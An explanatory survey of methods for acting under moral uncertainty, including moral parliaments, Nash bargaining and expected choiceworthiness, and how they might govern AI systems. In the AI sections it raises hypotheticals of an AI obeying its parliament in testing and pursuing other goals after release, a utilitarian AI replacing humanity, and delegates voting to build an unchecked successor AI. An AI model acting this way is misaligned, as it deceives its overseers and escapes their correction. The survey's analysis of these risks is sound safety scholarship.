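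Greaves and Cotton-Barratt question how the Nash method handles compromise, using the example of a donor, James, who is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare is the better cause. Suppose every pound he gives to a cause does as much good as the last. Under MEC, he should give everything to one cause, unless the two are exactly tied. With the worst results as the disagreement point, the Nash method lets him split his budget in proportion to his credences, which many people would like to do. But it ranks a 60/40 split equal to tossing a weighted coin to decide where the whole budget goes, since the expected values are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss the coin. If they're right, the method doesn't capture why those people want to split.

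Newberry and Ord's parliament does even worse. Its delegates are also indifferent between a 60/40 split and a 60/40 lottery, so they have no incentive to make a deal, even though this compromise could hardly be easier to carry out. The poverty option gets 60 votes, so James gives it everything.

### Giving each theory a budget

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that James should split his money. Under the principle they call Proportionality, if you have 60 percent credence in a theory, you should use 60 percent of your resources as that theory recommends. They note that some large donors in the effective altruism movement already seem to give this way.

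Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) supports splitting a donation between charities only by coincidence. In Newberry and Ord's example, Jane has 60 percent credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is worth five for soup kitchens, and 40 percent in a theory on which a dollar for soup kitchens is worth five for deworming. If she gives *d* percent of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8*d*. This is highest when *d* is 100, so under MEC the soup kitchens get nothing.

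Under an alternative, the Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory's representative gets a share of the money in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The representatives spend their shares as they like unless they can agree on something better, in which case the Nash bargaining solution determines the terms. Jane has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, and their representatives have nothing to trade, so she splits her donation 60/40.

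A different donor is evenly divided between a view on which creating happy people is good and a view on which creating anyone is wrong. If her representatives simply split the money in proportion to her credences, they would fund a fertility programme and a contraception programme, and the effects would cancel out. On both views, malaria nets are better than doing nothing, so the representatives agree to spend everything on nets instead.

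This is an attractive way to handle donations, but the split comes from the initial division of property, not from the bargaining. The coin-toss problem also partly remains. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that when a representative is indifferent to a proposed contract, it is appropriate for the person either to act on it or not. By the same reasoning, Jane could appropriately toss a weighted coin for her whole fortune, because both representatives would be indifferent to that.

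For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket instead of money. In one of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Someone is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which each animal counts the same, and Shelly Kagan's, which is assumed here to count a canary a quarter as much as a giraffe. Blocking the giraffes' shaft is worth 10 on both views. Blocking the canaries' shaft is worth 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither saves some of each species and is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's. A coin toss between the two shafts would be worth 15 and 7.5, so the representatives agree to block neither.

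When no deal is possible, you act on the result of the lottery. If you have 10 percent credence that you should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, there is a 10 percent chance that you push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version in which you take the option most likely to win the lottery, which is close to Newberry and Ord's plurality step. In this version, a theory with 10 percent credence still determines how you give 10 percent of a donation, but it doesn't affect whether you push the man.

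### One decision or many

A more serious problem for all the bargaining approaches, as with Kira's dinner, is that the answer depends on how much is decided at once. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to preventing human extinction or to local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table gives the value of each combination on utilitarianism, then on common sense.

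| | Prevent extinction | Help the homeless |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one | 10, −10 | −9, −9 |
| Let two die | 9, 9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny makes both choices together, the Nash solution is to let two die and prevent extinction, which is nearly ideal on both theories. If she makes them separately, the theories have nothing to trade within either choice, so she tosses a fair coin for each. The two tosses have an expected value of 0 on both theories, and there is a one-in-four chance that she kills someone and then funds the cause that utilitarianism ranks far lower. If the table's numbers share a scale, MEC gives the better answer either way because it adds up the values.

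Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, connect this problem to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Anyone who obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, and never goes against a preference that all the theories share, must maximize a weighted sum of the theories' values, with the same weights for every decision. Some set of weights always fits a single Nash choice, but there may not be one set that fits a whole series of them.

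Suppose two theories, T1 and T2, have equal credence and a disagreement point of 0. In the first of two decisions, each theory's favourite option is worth 1 on that theory and 0 on the other. The second is the same, except that T1's favourite is worth 2 on T1. Under the Nash method, a fair coin settles each decision, for an expected total of 1.5 on T1 and 1 on T2. Letting T2 decide the first and T1 the second would give totals of 2 and 1, which is better on T1 and no worse on T2. The theorem isn't a demanding test of good sense, though, since My Favourite Theory passes it by giving one theory all the weight.

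Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their parliament can also make a series of choices that is worse, on every theory, than another series it could have made. This can happen with three theories of equal credence and three separate motions. Each motion is worth 1 on two of the theories and −3 on the third, and the theory that loses is different each time. Every motion passes with two-thirds of the votes, and together they are worth −1 on every theory. Delegates who considered the motions together would reject all three.

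Combining more decisions reduces the problem, and a single decision covering a whole life would remove it. But Newberry and Ord admit that nobody could work out what a parliament would decide about every choice a person will ever face. This weakens their argument that imagining a parliament may be easier in practice than calculating expected choiceworthiness, as does the trouble Kira's parliament had with one dinner.

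Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person should treat any plan she can decide on now as a single decision. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, so she gets the better answer. The rule is sensible for choices a person faces together, but it doesn't help with choices she can't foresee. It also means that two people with the same credences and opportunities might have to act differently because one is better at planning.

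### Cycles and the price of avoiding fanaticism

Newberry and Ord regard voting cycles as a major theoretical defect of the parliament. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options as follows.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Someone who starts with A and follows her parliament would swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. If she paid a little for each swap, she would end up with A again and less money.

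MEC can't produce such a cycle if each option has a fixed value, but the values may not be fixed when the theories have no natural common scale. One proposal is to stretch each theory's values to cover the same range over the available options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether all sentient animals count morally or only humans.

| Proposal | All sentient animals count | Only humans count |
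|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to the poor | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah has equal credence in the two views and receives only the first three proposals, this version of MEC favours eradicating the disease. If he also receives the rat research proposal, it favours cash transfers, although the rat research was never a serious contender. The Nash solution changes in the same way if the disagreement point is the worst available result for each theory. For both methods, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose ignoring an option when setting the scale or the disagreement point if some alternative is better on one theory and at least as good on every other.

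In their 2019 working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because of the coin toss and Jenny's two choices. They thought the most plausible reason to resist this conclusion was fanaticism, to which the Nash method is somewhat more resistant than MEC. The version they published in 2024 leaves open which of the two is better.

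But resisting fanaticism creates other problems. Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead about uncertainty over facts. Imagine that you can exchange a certain benefit for a 99 percent chance of a vastly larger one, and then repeat the exchange, losing 1 percent of your remaining chance each time. Every exchange looks worthwhile, but after a thousand of them you have only about one chance in 23,000 of getting an enormous benefit. You can accept this gamble, which is reckless. You can refuse one of the exchanges, however large the prize, which is timid. Or you can approve of every exchange and still prefer the original benefit to the final gamble, which makes your preferences circular.

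MEC is reckless in this sense unless one limits how large the stakes can be, and the parliament's preferences can be circular. Newberry and Ord call circularity "almost a necessary price" of avoiding fanaticism, but Beckstead's result also allows a third option, timid methods, which they suggest exploring.

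## Could an AI system be guided by a moral parliament?

Newberry and Ord don't discuss AI, but other writers saw that their procedure for a person unsure about morality might also suit a machine whose designers are unsure or disagree about what it should value. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes an automated moral parliament, in which a program simulates the delegates and an AI system does what they decide. In its example, utilitarianism has 40 percent of the seats, and Kantianism and virtue ethics have 30 percent each.

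Hendrycks argues that it would be dangerous for a powerful AI to follow any single moral theory. A utilitarian AI might decide that humans use resources inefficiently and replace them with digital life. A Kantian AI would follow strict moral rules but wouldn't try to make anyone's life better. Even a theory that everyone accepts today could be mistaken. For example, an advanced AI built in the 1960s might have made that decade's prejudices permanent.

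In Hendrycks's example, the utilitarian delegates agree to give up replacing humanity, and in return the Kantians support making humans as well off as possible. Whether utilitarians would actually accept such a deal depends on how much better they think replacement is. Suppose they rate it at 1, a flourishing human future at 0.001 and bare human survival at 0. Under the imagined lottery, they would gain only 0.0003 from the Kantians' 30 votes for flourishing but lose about 0.01 for each vote they gave up, so they would refuse. If the other 60 delegates then split evenly between two plans that keep humans alive, replacement wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the others.

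Hendrycks admits that a parliament "does not guarantee that AIs would be beneficial for us", but thinks it would probably make catastrophe less likely. His view seems reasonable for the deals he has in mind, where each side cares about something different.

Even a perfect parliament would only settle what an AI should aim at, not ensure that the AI pursues it. Hendrycks recalls that Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted afterwards. An AI could likewise obey its parliament during testing and pursue other goals after release, and no voting rule would prevent that.

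### Training theories to vote

Two years before Hendrycks's proposal, Ecoffet and Lehman built something similar on a tiny scale. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise its score, to train an agent on trolley problems set on a small grid. A runaway trolley heads towards a group of people, and the agent can stand on a switch to divert it towards someone else or, in some versions, push a large man into its path.

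In one method, which they called Nash voting, each theory had its own learner with a limited budget to spend on votes for or against each action. The agent weighted the votes by credence and took the action with the highest total. When the agent faced a single problem with two options, neither learner gained anything by saving its budget, so each spent it all on its preferred action. The theory with more credence therefore always won, however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two problems in a row, and the learners had no information about how many people the second would endanger, they saved some votes if little was at stake in the first.

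Budget voting also failed to produce compromises. In a version of the trolley problem with three options, the utilitarian learner counted everyone harmed, while the deontological learner counted only harms the agent caused and treated pushing the man as especially bad. Diverting the trolley towards two people was the obvious compromise, but the agent never chose it, apart from a few glitches in training.

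Compromises sometimes appeared after Ecoffet and Lehman changed the training. Each learner now faced an opponent that might be utilitarian, deontological or an invented variant. It couldn't tell which, so it couldn't tailor its votes to beat that opponent. This modestly supports the idea behind Newberry and Ord's deceived delegates, that voters compromise more when they know too little to exploit their advantage. But the learners knew the voting rule and were unsure about their opponents, whereas the delegates are wrong about the rule. The learners also couldn't make deals.

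The other method, variance voting, removes tactics altogether. A program scores each action on each theory, rescales the theories' scores to have the same variance, weights them by credence and adds them up. The table shows this method applied to the three-option problem, with five people in the trolley's path and equal credence in the two theories.

| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Weighted total |
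|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Diverting the trolley wins here whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 75 percent. The table simplifies the method by measuring variance within this one choice. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations the agent might face, which gives a theory's votes more weight when the stakes under that theory are higher than usual.

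Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option no one should choose can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the ordinary two-option problem, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. It is never the best option under either theory, but adding it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The large utilitarian penalty for doomsday increases the variance of the utilitarian scores, so normalising them shrinks the gap between the other two options. With five people on the track, and variance again measured within the one choice, the agent needs just over 50 percent credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley without the doomsday option, and about 89 percent with it. A designer could delete an option that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman found no obvious way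 to extend that fix to harder cases.

### Language models as delegates

A language model can argue for a moral theory without anyone writing down the theory's scores, so it seems a more natural delegate than a learner on a grid. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a parliament of language models in *Automated Parliaments*, drawing directly on Newberry and Ord. Each delegate consists of three models. One drafts an answer to a moral question, another revises the other delegates' drafts, and the third scores every final answer from 0 to 1 according to the delegate's own theory. The answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Although *Automated Parliaments* describes delegates who believe the vote will use proportional chances, this last step is the range voting that Newberry and Ord equate with MEC.

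They tested only the scoring, so their results don't show whether such delegates can bargain. Claude, Bard and ChatGPT scored 20 answers on three theories after seeing 40 examples scored by people, and their squared errors were 35 to 72 percent lower than when the same models gave one score for all three theories. The comparison is badly lopsided, because the baseline models saw no examples and no single number could have matched the human scores when the theories disagreed. For an answer insisting on honesty even when a lie would hurt no one, the human scores were 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics.

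Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, did let models deliberate. He ran two debates on a medical dilemma, each with six personas played by language models. Four personas appeared in both debates. The other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist in the first, and a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser in the second. With the new members, discussion turned towards moral injury, legal risk and public trust, and all four continuing personas reached different positions from those they had reached in the first debate. Two debates can't show how often this happens, but it raises a problem for a parliament. A delegate may accept a compromise but should keep judging it by her own theory. A persona that simply adopts another's view no longer represents the people who gave credence to its original theory.

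Discussion can shift models' moral judgments even when the models aren't representing a moral theory. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the acceptability of harming someone for the greater good, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion among two or three copies of the same model. In dilemmas involving direct personal harm, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale rose by about 80 percent after discussion. All six models became more accepting of such harm, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas involving indirect harm.

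Human groups also become more utilitarian when they deliberate, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The groups of models instead became less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between strangers and people close to them. If delegates for several theories shifted the same way, an automated parliament would favour utilitarianism more than that theory's share of seats justifies.

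Their judgments may also depend on how someone tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small irrelevant edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as one would expect from the models' ordinary inconsistency. Retelling the same dispute from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent. The instructions mattered even more. In a smaller sample, a model gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions only 35.7 percent of the time.

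These models were from 2024 and 2025, and a model told to apply one theory might be more consistent than one asked for its own verdict. A designer would still need to check that delegates vote the same way when someone rewords the motion.

### Who gets the seats?

A person using Newberry and Ord's method consults her own credences, but an AI's credences could come from its designers, its owners, its users or people who never agreed to live with it. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's beliefs or surveying the people affected. They also trained agents under many different credences, so that a designer could change the credences later without retraining.

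The allocation of seats depends heavily on what a survey asks. Suppose everyone in a country gives 10 percent credence to the view that insects matter morally and 90 percent to the view that they don't. The insect view gets 10 seats in 100 if the survey asks for credences, but none if it asks people which view they hold. Hendrycks moves between the two ideas, comparing the seats both to the probability that a theory is true and to the number of people who hold an ideology.

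In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024) treat credence as a measure of support in society. They describe a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. One contains a visible person in danger, and the other has a 50 percent chance of containing four people. A utilitarian view with 99 percent of the credence slightly favours the second room. On the view with the other 1 percent, leaving the visible person is 9,000 units worse than saving them. Under MEC, the robot saves the visible person, although only the view with 1 percent of the credence favours doing so.

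A parliament would send the robot to the other room by 99 votes to 1, and a much simpler rule would make the same choice. Szabo and colleagues propose choosing the action with the highest median score, with each theory weighted by its credence, and prove that this avoids fanaticism. The rule needs no negotiation but, unlike the parliament, it requires all the theories to score actions on a common scale.

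A later paper, *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025), argues that credences should also depend on the situation. The robot is now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade, and it can save either a patient or scarce insulin. Its small computer predicts distant consequences badly, so Szabo and Modgil give less weight to any evaluation that relies on such predictions.

| | Value of saving insulin | Weight | Value of saving patient | Weight |
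|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Two-level utilitarianism applies a rule when there is one, here a rule to save lives, and otherwise calculates consequences. Applying the rule takes little computation, so two-level utilitarianism gets far more weight when the robot evaluates saving the patient. As a result, the robot chooses to save the patient, even though both theories rank saving the insulin higher.

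Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data, and don't regard it as a defect. It's hard to agree, because a utilitarian theory can already account for any unreliability in the robot's predictions by valuing the insulin less. Changing the weights between options makes the robot override both theories instead. Their proof covers MEC and similar methods that allow separate weights for each action. In a parliament that keeps the same seats throughout a vote, every delegate would vote for the insulin.

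An AI could also update the allocation of seats itself. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes that an AI hold a wide spread of value systems and change that spread only as much as new moral arguments or experiences require. The AI would do this within a constitution that protects people's welfare and their ability to keep developing moral philosophy. This avoids making one generation's credences permanent, but someone still has to decide what counts as new moral evidence.

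In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) would give the parliament's seats to people. Under this proposal, advanced AI should follow a process that responds to everyone's values and how strongly they hold them, so that 51 percent of the population can't simply impose its wishes. John calls this "a real life moral parliament" because it gives a say to people's moral theories as well as to the people themselves. In the discussion that followed, John favoured Nash bargaining, with equal weight for everyone's values.

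A reader who had used Nash bargaining in a moral parliament replied that its results were very sensitive to the default, or disagreement point. Suppose option A is worth 2 on one worldview and 10 on another, while option B is worth 4 and 6, all measured from the world's current course. Nash bargaining picks the option with the higher product, so B wins by 24 to 20. But if the default is the worst possible outcome, which is 10,000 points lower on the first worldview and 2 points lower on the second, A wins by about 120,000 to 80,000. John agreed that this was a problem and expected that a workable system would have to sacrifice someone's interests or some desirable property.

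Another reader raised the problem of threats. These are more worrying in a parliament of real people than in a parliament of theories, because a government or a company can make the default worse for everyone else. A third reader doubted that anyone would face John's choice, since companies mostly sell models to carry out specific instructions, and customers may not want a model with a grand moral plan.

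### Fanatics and the imagined lottery

Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* makes a more disturbing objection to a parliament of people. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In the version Cederborg criticizes, delegates for billions of people negotiate under Newberry and Ord's imagined lottery.

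Suppose one delegate in a million represents fanatics who want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. The other delegates rate the worst punishment an AI could devise at −10 billion and a lesser punishment at −1,000. They think the worst punishment has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, which gives it an expected value of −10,000, so they offer to vote for the lesser one if the fanatics do too. The fanatics accept, because they prefer near certainty of the lesser punishment to a tiny chance of the worst. Almost every vote goes to the lesser punishment, so the AI carries it out. Without the deal, the fanatics could not have won, because the vote is actually decided by plurality.

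This is the doomsday-button problem with far higher stakes, because a sufficiently clever AI can always think of a worse punishment. No deal is possible if the fanatics' desire for extra punishment grows exactly as fast as the others' dread of it, but designers of a powerful AI shouldn't rely on this being true.

Cederborg suggests ignoring any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. The fanatics would then lose their bargaining power. Taken literally, though, the rule also excludes the ordinary view that a murderer deserves prison, if the murderer objects. Designers could instead require a minimum number of supporters for a seat, but they would then be deciding which minorities have no say.

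The lottery also creates a practical difficulty, because the delegates have to believe in it. A language model trained on public text may well have read that the option with the most votes actually wins. If the delegates know this, a majority has no need to bargain.

One way around this is to do without delegates who hold beliefs. A program could calculate the deal that each side would accept if a lottery were going to decide, and then apply plurality. The lottery would be an assumption in a formula, so no delegate would have to believe in it. But the designers would have to supply every theory's values and the exact terms of the bargain, and much of the parliament's appeal was that delegates could work those out for themselves.

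### How often it votes, and what it builds

Ecoffet and Lehman's agents vote at every step, which suits a program that moves one square at a time but also creates opportunities for manipulation. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that, under budget voting, one theory's learner might steer the agent into situations where other theories have a lot at stake, so that those theories' learners use up their votes. Frequent votes also expose an AI to the cycles and missed trades that affect a person's parliament.

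In Cederborg's thought experiment, by contrast, the delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build. A single vote can't produce a cycle across decisions, but it also gives the delegates no later chance to correct a mistake.

A parliament that votes repeatedly could still make an irreversible choice. In the LessWrong thread on formalizing the parliament, a participant described a problem they called ensemble stability, which two workshops had failed to solve. Suppose an AI run by several value systems is about to build a more powerful successor, and someone proposes that the successor represent only some of them. Delegates for the included systems vote in favour and the rest vote against, so a majority can permanently exclude a minority. The workshops found no voting system that reliably prevented this. The alternative was a special rule for building successors, but that requires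 a definition of "successor" with no loopholes, which is hard to write.

Another participant thought the imagined lottery might help, since delegates who fear exclusion could agree in advance never to vote for such proposals. In the earlier example, with 60 delegates for one theory and 40 for another, this would work if the delegates expected to keep finding deals like the one described there. Keeping the parliament would then be worth 0.64 and 0.44 per decision to the two sides, while a single draw for permanent control would be worth 0.60 and 0.40, so both would rather keep the parliament. If they expect no such deals, they lose nothing by voting for a successor that serves only their own theory. The vote is then 60 to 40, and under plurality the AI builds a successor with no parliament.
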